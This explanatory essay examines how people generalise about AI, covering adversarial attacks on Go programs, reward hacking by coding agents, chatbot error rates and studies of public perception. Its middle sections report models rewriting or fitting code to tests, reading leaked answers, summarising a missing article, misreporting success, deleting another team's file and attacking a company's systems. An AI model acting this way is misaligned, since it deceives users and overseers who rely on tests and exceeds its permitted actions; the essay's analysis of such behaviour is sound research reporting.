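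Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program purely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In the version published in 2023, the adversary won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

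Amateurs could beat the adversary at Go, but it beat KataGo by getting the program to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move. Human experts learned the technique and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

Later attempts to fix the weakness had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

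- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary, but further training brought the adversary's win rate back up to 92 per cent.
- The researchers put an attacker and a defender through nine rounds of training against each other. Two fresh adversaries then beat the final defender in 90 and 81 per cent of games, the second after less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute. Deeper search by the defender made this second attack less effective.
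- They replaced the type of neural network, and the new program lost to the same kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never explore such positions. People can explain the danger to a novice, but the trained programs kept failing on slight variations of it.

KataGo's record came from games against opponents who were trying to play well, so it was good evidence of how the program would do in such games but not in strange ones. People naturally expect a program that can beat every professional to beat any opponent that amateurs can beat, because a human that strong would, but KataGo's record didn't justify that expectation.

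### Language models rewarded for passing tests

Developers also use reinforcement learning to post-train language models. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes training on tasks from real software projects, in which the model earns its reward when its code passes the project's tests. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.

Suppose the benefit office wants a function that approves anyone who earned less than €1,200 in each of three months, and supplies two tests:

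| Monthly earnings | Expected result |
|---|---|
| €1,000, €1,000, €1,000 | approve |
| €1,000, €1,500, €1,000 | refuse |

A correct function compares every month with the limit. But a function that checks only the second month also passes both tests and earns the full reward, even though it would approve someone who earned €5,000 in the third. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, calls this kind of failure visible-test overfitting. One sign it lists is code that checks for a test's own sample inputs.

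Strictly speaking, reward hacking happens during training. A model gets no reward when outsiders test it or customers use it, so if it cheats then, it probably learned to do so in training. Most researchers call both reward hacking.

### How often models cheat

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published some of the first detailed measurements. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks. On a second set, where o3 could see all of the scoring code, it cheated more than 43 times as often. On one task it cheated in every run. When asked to write a fast program, for example, o3 wrote one that returned the answer the scoring system had already worked out.

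With both the plan and the task in o3's context, METR then asked it ten times whether that plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. The boat had no information about what a race was for, but a lack of information about the goal can't explain what o3 did.

Instructions not to cheat made little difference to o3 on one task METR tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results, with 20 runs for each wording of the prompt. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of runs with the original prompt, 80 per cent when told not to cheat, and 95 per cent when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. The difference between 80 and 95 per cent is three runs, so the last instruction may not have increased planned cheating.

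Cheating is often hard to distinguish from a clever solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes existing coding tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. If the description implies that a function should return 4, a test might require 5. The models' instructions were to follow the description, so any model that passed had broken them.

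GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the impossible tasks that involved large software projects and had one altered test. When the original test remained alongside a contradictory one, it passed 54 per cent. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9 per cent.

These rates depended heavily on the setup. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate was 92 per cent under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under one telling it to stop and report flawed tests. Rates stayed above 85 per cent under a prompt that asked for code that followed the description and left out the words "pass all tests", which suggests that the models were not just obeying that instruction. On the large projects, letting GPT-5 hand a faulty task back to a human cut its rate from 54 to 9 per cent. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

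### Newer models and newer tests

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested four models from 2026 on the impossible tasks, and the models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of them. The same models cheated at most 2 per cent of the time on EvilGenie, another reward-hacking test.

Roth and colleagues also built their own test by leaving the solution and the checks for 89 tasks in a folder the agent could open. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened these files in 34.5 per cent of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 per cent. Some of this may not be cheating, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not forbid reading them. After a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell to 15.9 per cent, while Gemini's rose to 59.8 per cent. When the instructions prohibited reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was zero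 and Gemini's was 16.3 per cent.

The models ranked differently on different tests. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, cheated most often of the four on the folder test and least often on the impossible tasks. Reading a leaked answer and writing code to fit a wrong test are evidently different behaviors, so a model that rarely does one may still often do the other.

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how many hours skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust.

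The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the December 2026 results, this share ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

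A low rate on such a test is encouraging, but the rate may be higher on harder work. Roth and colleagues found more cheating on tasks that took models longer. Gui gave models new problems in an environment where they could not obtain the answers. Nearly every model still looked for them, mostly on the hardest problems. METR warned in June that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection.

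### What a passed test proves

If training rewarded a coding agent for passing tests, some of its programs will have faults that the tests don't cover. Someone who thinks of the agent as autocomplete will expect random slips instead, such as a misspelt name or a forgotten case. Tests are good at catching those, so a pass will look to that person like proof that the work is done.

Suppose that correct programs always pass the tests, while wrong programs pass 10 per cent of the time if their errors are random and 80 per cent if the agent fits its code to the tests whenever it gets stuck.

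| | Chance that a passing program is correct: random slips | Chance that a passing program is correct: code fitted to tests |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task (70% of programs correct) | 96% | 74% |
| Hard task (10% of programs correct) | 53% | 12% |

On the easy task, for instance, 70 of every 100 programs are correct. With fitted code, 24 of the 30 wrong ones also pass, so 70 of the 94 passing programs are correct. A pass is the weakest evidence that a program is correct on the hard task, where the user may most want to rely on it. On an impossible task, a pass shows that the agent cheated.

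Users have reason to want to rely on tests because highly capable agents are sold as able to work without supervision, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions by the company Transluce, which found that agents often misreported their success and rated nearly 2 per cent of the sessions as severe. Agents can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on a test.

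None of this research asked users what they thought a coding agent was, so it can't show that the idea of autocomplete led anyone to trust a bad program. Experience with human programmers could produce the same trust. METR paid people according to their scores on its tasks and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did, though people had other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late. A manager who has learned from honest colleagues that code that passes its tests usually works may expect the same of an agent's code. Haste could also explain the misplaced trust, as it probably does in the court filings.

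When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the models, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. To limit cheating, a user could let the agent work with one set of tests and judge the result with another set that the agent can't see.

### One product, two kinds of failure

The division between language models and agents trained by reward is hard to maintain if the same product can both invent a court case and cheat on a test. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

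Sometimes a single output seems to belong to both. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of small tasks, one of which had an empty instruction file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing. It then read the scoring program, which checked only the answer's format, and wrote a summary of the nonexistent article.

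Claude wrote the summary just after finding that there was no article, whereas ChatGPT had no case collection to consult when it invented cases for the New York lawyers. A reader who saw only the summary would miss this difference and call it a hallucination. Retrieval would not have helped Claude, because there was nothing to retrieve, but a scoring program that gave full marks for reporting the missing file might have helped. The distinction is still not sharp, since tests that give no credit for "I don't know" also encourage ordinary hallucinations.

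Failures similar to reward hacking also occur outside reinforcement learning. Rogero describes predictive models that were supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia. Like the boat, they did well on the measure without doing the intended task, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

The four families no longer divide products into separate groups, but the distinction still helps explain where a behaviour came from. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model cheated more in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, which is consistent with the models' training on coding problems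 with automatic checks. Both versions in each pair are language models, so next-token prediction alone can't explain the difference.

Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Reward training also does not always lead to cheating. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many variants of reinforcement learning in which models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for exploits.

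The distinction also helps a user find errors. A model tends to invent facts about obscure subjects, which its weights store poorly, whether or not its answers are scored. Reward hacking is more likely where a task is hard and the check is weak. An agent can also change the check itself, which a model that only scores X-rays can't do. When Claude models cheated on the impossible tasks with contradictory tests, they mostly rewrote the tests, despite instructions not to. Zhong and colleagues prevented that by making the test files read-only, though models could still write code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

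## One product name, many language models

Language models from different companies, and successive versions from one company, can behave very differently. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

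### From a guess rate to an error rate

Artificial Analysis calls this figure the hallucination rate, which makes it easy to misread. A rate of 59 per cent does not mean that 59 per cent of the model's answers are wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the test, gives the definition:

guess rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

Correct answers don't enter into it. To find the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, one also needs its accuracy:

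share answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 per cent of the questions correctly and guessed wrongly on 11 per cent of the rest, or about 4.6 per cent of all questions. Artificial Analysis reported a net score of 48 for Claude Opus 5.5, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a guess rate of 50 per cent, that implies an accuracy of about 65 per cent.

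| Out of 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 21% |

Artificial Analysis did not state GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy in the announcement, but only one model was more accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore at least as accurate as Opus 5.5, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 21 per cent of all the questions.

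Opus 5.5 gave 170 more right answers than Argon and 154 more wrong ones, so the better choice depends on how serious an error is. With one point off for each wrong answer, Opus scores 475 and Argon 459. Kalai and colleagues propose taking off nine points for each wrong answer when a model should be 90 per cent sure before it answers. Argon then scores 291 and Opus −925, though Opus might decline more often if its instructions explained the penalty.

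These questions are much harder than those most people ask a chatbot. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the original set of 6,000, which covered 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the October 2026 edition has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Both editions test what a model can recall, so their scores are a poor guide to how well a product answers when it searches the web first.

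The choice of questions also affects the rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a guess rate of 15 per cent for Argon on the earlier edition and 4 per cent on the new one. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed, from 51 to 50 per cent.

### New versions and different routes

In November 2025, Anthropic's models had the three lowest guess rates on the original test. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate below 30 per cent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had one more than three times as high. This difference between Claude and Gemini did not hold for later models. A year later, Google had the two lowest rates, and Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on half the questions it couldn't answer correctly.

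OpenAI's models also changed quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate fell from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. But a newer version isn't always more cautious. On the same edition of the test, the rate was 50 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 59 per cent for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

Even one version of a model can behave differently depending on how people access it. Before the American elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) reports that 14 per cent of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot got the same number of questions, the other four must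 have averaged between 7 and 8 per cent, so the overall rate is a poor guide to most of the seven.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. This interface lets programmers send text to a model from their own software, and it may leave out instructions, searches or filters that the company adds on its website. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. If so, using the developer interface made little difference in this case. The objection is still reasonable in principle, and the website's error rate is the one that matters for most voters.

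### Four distinctions

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026), a psychologist at Yonsei University in Seoul, argues that common mistakes about language models come from treating different things as the same. Lin proposes four distinctions, which can be used to describe how such systems differ.

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, but the products people use also depend on post-training, instructions and tools. How people use these products also affects the results. In one trial that Lin describes, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors using conventional resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In a later trial, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately, and the model then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors who worked this way reached 82 to 85 per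 cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for those using conventional resources.

**Learned distribution and single sample.** A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, but a user sees only one answer. Suppose a model asked for the benefit office's income limit gives a probability of 0.7 to the right figure and 0.3 to last year's. A product that always picks the most probable answer will be right every time, while one that picks in proportion to the probabilities will be wrong in three conversations out of ten on average. Developers can choose something in between with a setting called temperature, T. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the right figure's chance becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84 per cent. A user who asks only once can't tell from the answer which method the product uses.

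Information can be in the model's weights, in the context, or in outside storage such as logs, user profiles and document collections. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has probably fetched the name from a stored profile, and deleting the profile would remove it. A name that the model learned in training is in the weights, and users can't remove it with a delete button.

**Competence and agency.** A model can do a task well without having beliefs, wishes or intentions. Lin uses "agency" for these mental states, so a coding agent that takes a hundred steps towards a goal need not have agency in this sense. Likewise, a model's lack of human-like understanding does not show that it will do a task badly.

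### "Just autocomplete"

The slogan that language models are just autocomplete accurately describes pretraining, and the models still generate output by predicting the next token at each step. According to Lin, it is a mistake to infer from this what a whole product can do. Post-training changes the predictions, and when software treats some of the output as commands, predicting the next token becomes a way of choosing actions. The results of those actions are added to the context and affect the next prediction.

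Lin's main example is GeneGPT, which connected Codex, a language model from OpenAI, to US government genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on genetics questions, while language models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Part of this gain came from the databases, which already held the answers, so the result is better evidence for the value of looking things up than for any hidden ability in the model.

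Work in mathematics tests the slogan more directly. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes solutions, a program scores them, and the model uses the best ones to propose more, over many rounds. On 67 problems, it matched the best known results in most cases and improved on them in several. Someone who knew only that the model had learned to continue text would not have expected these results.

Lin recommends stating the tools, instructions and sampling settings along with any claim about what a model can do.

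### "A removable safety filter"

Post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills. Another of the six misconceptions Lin lists is that it only adds a thin layer of politeness and refusals, which anyone can remove to get back a neutral model. The model wasn't neutral before post-training, because its training text reflected the views and gaps of the people who wrote and selected it. Products do often have separate filters that block certain requests or answers, and a company can switch those off without retraining the model.

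DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, is restricted both by filters in DeepSeek's app and by its training. In the app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Anyone who runs the weights on another computer avoids these filters, but the model may still refuse to answer or give the Chinese government's position, because post-training built that behaviour into the weights. A business that installed R1 on its own machines to avoid censorship would therefore remove only part of it.

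But the belief is less wrong than Lin's heading suggests. After independent groups trained R1 further on factual answers to the suppressed questions, it refused fewer political questions and kept its reasoning ability. Other groups edited or removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship and largely preserved the model's scores on standard tests. Lin therefore calls the censorship "partly editable". To test whether such a change damages anything else, Lin suggests comparing the model before and after the change, with the same outside filters.

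The same distinction is relevant to Anthropic's reply about the voting test. Using the developer interface can switch off safeguards outside the model, but it doesn't remove anything that post-training put into Claude's weights.

### Errors in publishers' policies

Lin applies the framework to the AI policies of the academic publisher SAGE and two psychology associations, as they stood in April 2026. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin considers this an example of the autocomplete mistake, because the wording contrasts language with science and ignores systems that retrieve papers and check claims. That criticism seems harsh, since APS warns that models *can* produce such content, which is true of every model described above.

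Other passages support Lin's case better. SAGE and APS both warn that some models have incomplete knowledge because their training data stops at a certain date. The warning applies to a model that relies on its weights, but a product that searches current journals may find a paper from last week. The American Psychological Association (APA) tells authors that the organisation running the AI will probably have access to whatever they enter. That depends on the product, since an author can run a model with public weights on her own computer. SAGE and APS also state that these systems cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. That is an open question, and a rule requiring authors to check their work would not need to assume an answer.

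Lin found no example of the filter mistake, since the policies say little about post-training. It is also unclear whether any of these errors did harm. In a study Lin cites, about 70 per cent of journals had AI policies, but AI-assisted writing was about as common in those journals as in the rest. Whatever the policies said about the technology, authors seem to have largely ignored them.

### Veterans' contracts marked for cancellation

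An American case from 2025 shows how much the details of a system can matter. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then led by Elon Musk, wanted to cancel contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care or government, wrote a script that used a language model to judge whether each contract was "munchable", meaning the department could do without it. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and describes it in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts* and in a companion article on the script's instructions to the model.

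The script used an older, general-purpose model from OpenAI and gave it only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. For a 25,000-word contract, the model received about a tenth of the text. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could accept more than fifty times as much text. Lavingia replied that he had to use an older model that the department already had a contract for. General statements about "OpenAI's models" therefore did not reliably describe the one he had.

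The model's instructions were to keep contracts that directly supported patient care and to mark for cancellation those that concerned diversity programmes or work the department's own employees could easily do. Contracts describe the supplier's work, but they rarely show whether the hospital has staff who could do it. The model still had to answer, using part of the document and whatever information about hospitals it had retained from training.

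The script also prompted the model for each contract's value. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or $37.4 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Sorting the results by value would have revealed the repeated figure. The government publishes the value of its contracts, so looking up the values would have been cheaper and more accurate than using any language model.

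The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research, but it could not determine how much the script had influenced those decisions. The department defended the review as a common-sense precedent and said its employees reviewed contracts several times before a decision to cancel.

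This is hard to blame on a false belief about language models. Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and acting on its output, and that he knew other people would check the list. He blamed a lack of time and proper tools, and a presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. His superiors may have trusted the list more than he did, but ProPublica's account doesn't show what they believed. A newer model reading whole contracts would probably have got more of the values right, but it would have lacked the facts about staffing, and agencies would still have had to make cuts at the same speed.

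### Buying translation as "AI"

Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a case in which neither the buyer nor outside researchers could tell what kind of system the buyer had. An emergency call centre in Ohio introduced software that translates text messages sent to 911, and advertised it as working in 55 languages. The supplier, which used Microsoft's translation service, gave the centre no figures on how well the translation worked, and Microsoft gave no access to the model. After repeated attempts to find out, the researchers were still not certain how the service was built.

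Court and colleagues argue that the term "AI" makes translation systems and chatbots look alike to buyers. A translation system should translate a message faithfully, while a chatbot should produce a helpful reply, and success at one task is weak evidence of success at the other. Older translation systems also differ in design from those built on large language models. A buyer who thinks of all of these as one technology may take a good experience with a chatbot in English as evidence that an AI product can handle emergency messages in Nepali.

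Two colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali both had trouble using the service. It was meant to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages, and it recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script. Most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters, and the Nepali-speaking colleague wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard. People in the community could find these problems by sending a few messages, without knowing how a neural network works.

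The paper does not show that the centre bought the service because it confused translation with chatbots. Court and colleagues did not test what the staff believed, and they mention other pressures, such as marketing, a lack of guidance and the idea that any translation is better than none. The centre already had human interpreters for voice calls, and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024. But the buyer could not tell from the label "AI-powered" which system this was or what its makers had tested it on.

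### What language models have in common

There is also a good argument for treating language models as one kind of thing. Companies train them on overlapping text with similar methods and often post-train them towards the same polite, helpful style. If they also make the same mistakes, a lesson from one may hold for most of the others.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Some of the extra agreement must come from wrong options that anyone would find plausible. But the errors of larger and more accurate models were strongly correlated even when the models came from different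 companies and had different designs.

This matters to anyone who uses one chatbot to check another. Suppose two models each get 20 per cent of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and random, they will both be right on 64 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3 per cent, so about 2 per cent of their shared answers will be wrong. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. They will both be right on 70 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 6 per cent, so nearly 8 per cent of their shared answers will be wrong.

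Different models also write alike. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the replies described time as either a river or a weaver. Across a range of open-ended requests, answers from different models had an average similarity of 71 to 82 per cent, depending on the pair. Writers who consult several chatbots for variety may get less of it than they expect.

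The same experiment can show both similarities and differences. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models and 313 people short puzzles about "if". In one, Mary says that Paul will get €50 if he mows the lawn, and he hasn't mowed it. People answered that he didn't get the money more than 88 per cent of the time on questions of this type. In another, Mary says that if John is hungry there is pizza in the oven, and John isn't hungry. In 57 per cent of their answers, people judged that the pizza was there anyway.

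Twelve of the 25 models followed strict logic, in which a false "if" clause doesn't determine whether the rest is true, so they generally matched neither of the human readings. Eight others read every "if" as "only if", which matched people's answers about the lawn but not about the pizza. GPT-4o followed strict logic, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same company, read "if" as "only if". On questions like the one about the lawn, Llama 3.3 gave the human answer 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 11 per cent.

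More precise labels did not predict the results either. Average accuracy, including easy control questions, was 63 per cent for open models and 67 per cent for closed ones. It was 64 per cent for models that use their whole network for every token and 66 per cent for those that use only parts of it. Models trained specially for reasoning did about as well as the others. None of these differences was statistically significant. The sample was uneven and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but the result suggests that knowing a model's narrower category is no substitute for testing that model.

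### When one group is enough

Treating language models as one group is safe when the conclusion depends only on something they share. Every model that Artificial Analysis describes gave some false answers, so a court can reasonably require lawyers to check every citation, whichever chatbot they used. Lin criticises courts that responded to the Mata case with orders about "AI use" in general, because the courts' concern was fabricated sources. An order about sources would also cover a case that a trainee invented.

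Rules about responsibility can also apply whichever model a company uses. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, a tribunal held the airline liable for false information from the chatbot on its website. Lin notes that the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might be separately responsible. Customers should not have to find out which model an airline uses before they can hold it responsible for false information on its website.

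Because language models share some errors, it is sensible to assume that a second model may repeat the first one's mistake unless a test on the same task shows otherwise. It is safer to consult a source outside both models, such as a court record, a published contract value or a speaker of the language.

But a statement about how often one model fails, or what it cannot do, may not be true of another. An election office deciding whether to link to a chatbot could not rely on the October test's average of 14 per cent, or on Claude's one in three after Anthropic released a new version. It would need to test the version its voters would use, on the website they would visit, with its own voting questions, and repeat the test when the version or the website changed.

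## Experiments on how people generalise about AI

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten said chatbots or named a particular one. Another 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction, 7 per cent images and videos, and 6 per cent generative AI or language models. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) lists the kinds of answer that at least 3 per cent of people gave, and none concerns risk scores or programs that decide benefit claims.

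Someone who hears that a hospital uses AI may therefore picture something like ChatGPT. They can still know that other AI systems differ, just as someone who thinks of a robin when asked about birds doesn't expect a penguin to fly. Finding out what people infer takes experiments, and psychologists and economists have run many.

### Changing only the word

The most direct test is to change only the word. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) first showed 397 people, mostly in Britain, one of ten terms each, including "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model", without describing any system. Participants rated statements about the term, such as whether it was complex, and the researchers calculated how much of the variation in the ratings came from the choice of term.

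| Rating | Variation due to the term |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility (having a clear picture of it) | 36% |
| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability | 14% |
| Human-likeness | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

The figures for familiarity and tangibility are less impressive than they look, because a computer really is more familiar than a sophisticated statistical model. The competence ratings matter more here. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than "algorithm", "automated system" or "machine learning", and as more human-like than most of the other terms.

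Yet this impression of competence disappeared when the same people considered specific tasks. They rated how well the thing they had read about would do 13 tasks, on a scale from 1 (worse than a human) through 3 (as well as a human) to 5 (better). Ratings varied widely by task. For "artificial intelligence", the estimated rating was about 3.8 for predicting the weather and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. Replacing the term changed the ratings by at most 0.14 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

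Langer and colleagues suspect the comparison with a human hid an effect, because participants may have treated every term as simply "not a human". That is possible, but the result still fits poorly with the argument that the word "AI" leads buyers to think a product has abilities it lacks.

In a second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system in a factory tells him which machine part to check. In the other, a system at a call centre evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls. The name of the system varied while the rest of the story stayed the same, and some participants read about a human manager instead.

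Participants considered the decision less fair when "artificial intelligence" made it than when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" did, and they trusted it less. They also trusted a "robot" more than artificial intelligence. The name made no difference to a longer, seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings of any system in the call centre story but the worst in the factory story.

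So the word influences some judgements, but here "AI" reduced trust, while critics of the label usually worry about too much of it. The participants also had very little other information. A hospital buying software has a demonstration, a price and perhaps a colleague's opinion, so the name probably matters less.

### From one system to another

*Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, tested whether people judge one system by another's failure. It reports 13 studies with 3,724 people, mostly about government benefits. In the first, participants read a news article about a real case in which the state of Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make wrong calculations.

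On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference. The gap also appeared in the other studies, including one with people who worked or had trained in technology, and ranged from roughly half a point to a full point.

The researchers attribute this to how similar people think algorithms are to one another. Participants rated the algorithms doing such work across the country as more alike (5.60) than the people doing it (4.46). To test the explanation, the researchers told some participants that different states use different contractors and that the resulting systems have very little in common.

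| What participants read | Rating for another algorithm | Rating for another person |
|---|---|---|
| The failure only | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The failure and a note that the systems, or people, differ widely | 4.64 | 4.45 |

With the note, the difference between algorithms and people was no longer significant. This is the best evidence in these experiments that believing algorithms are alike causes the inference, because weakening the belief weakened the inference. It also counts against the idea that people simply dislike algorithms, since the note gave them no reason to like algorithms better. But the note came close to telling participants the right answer, so a milder warning in a real news story might have less effect.

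The studies show that people generalise more about algorithms than about humans. They don't quite support the paper's subtitle, which states that people "overgeneralize" AI failures. To show that people generalise too much, one would have to know how often a fault in one state's system is accompanied by a fault in another's. Longoni and colleagues argue that the systems are unlikely to be similar, because agencies build their own or hire different contractors. But two contractors can easily make the same mistake if both rely on the same incomplete records.

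Most of the stories also said "algorithm" and never mentioned AI, and the two systems in each story did much the same job. Longoni's participants were therefore judging one system by a similar one, more like someone who hears that one city's buses break down and worries about the next city's than like the car buyers who had heard about rockets.

Three of the studies asked people what they would do. After reading about an algorithm's failure, participants said they would be less likely to apply for benefits from their own state if it used an algorithm. For disability benefits, the average response was 3.15 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's, on a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply. A claimant who gave up a benefit for this reason would be harmed. But the participants were only imagining that they needed the money, and people who do need it may apply regardless of what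 they have read.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested moral judgements in the same way and asked about a much broader group of systems. Participants read about either a human or an AI assistant that deliberately installs malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In a control version, the assistant installs ordinary software by the standard procedure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely others of its kind were to act immorally. The researchers call a change in these ratings moral spillover.

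| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

The ratings of assistants come from the first study, which had 720 participants. Sabotage by one chatbot hurt the reputation of chatbots in general, and sabotage by one human assistant did the same for human assistants. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. Manoli and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with Longoni's results.

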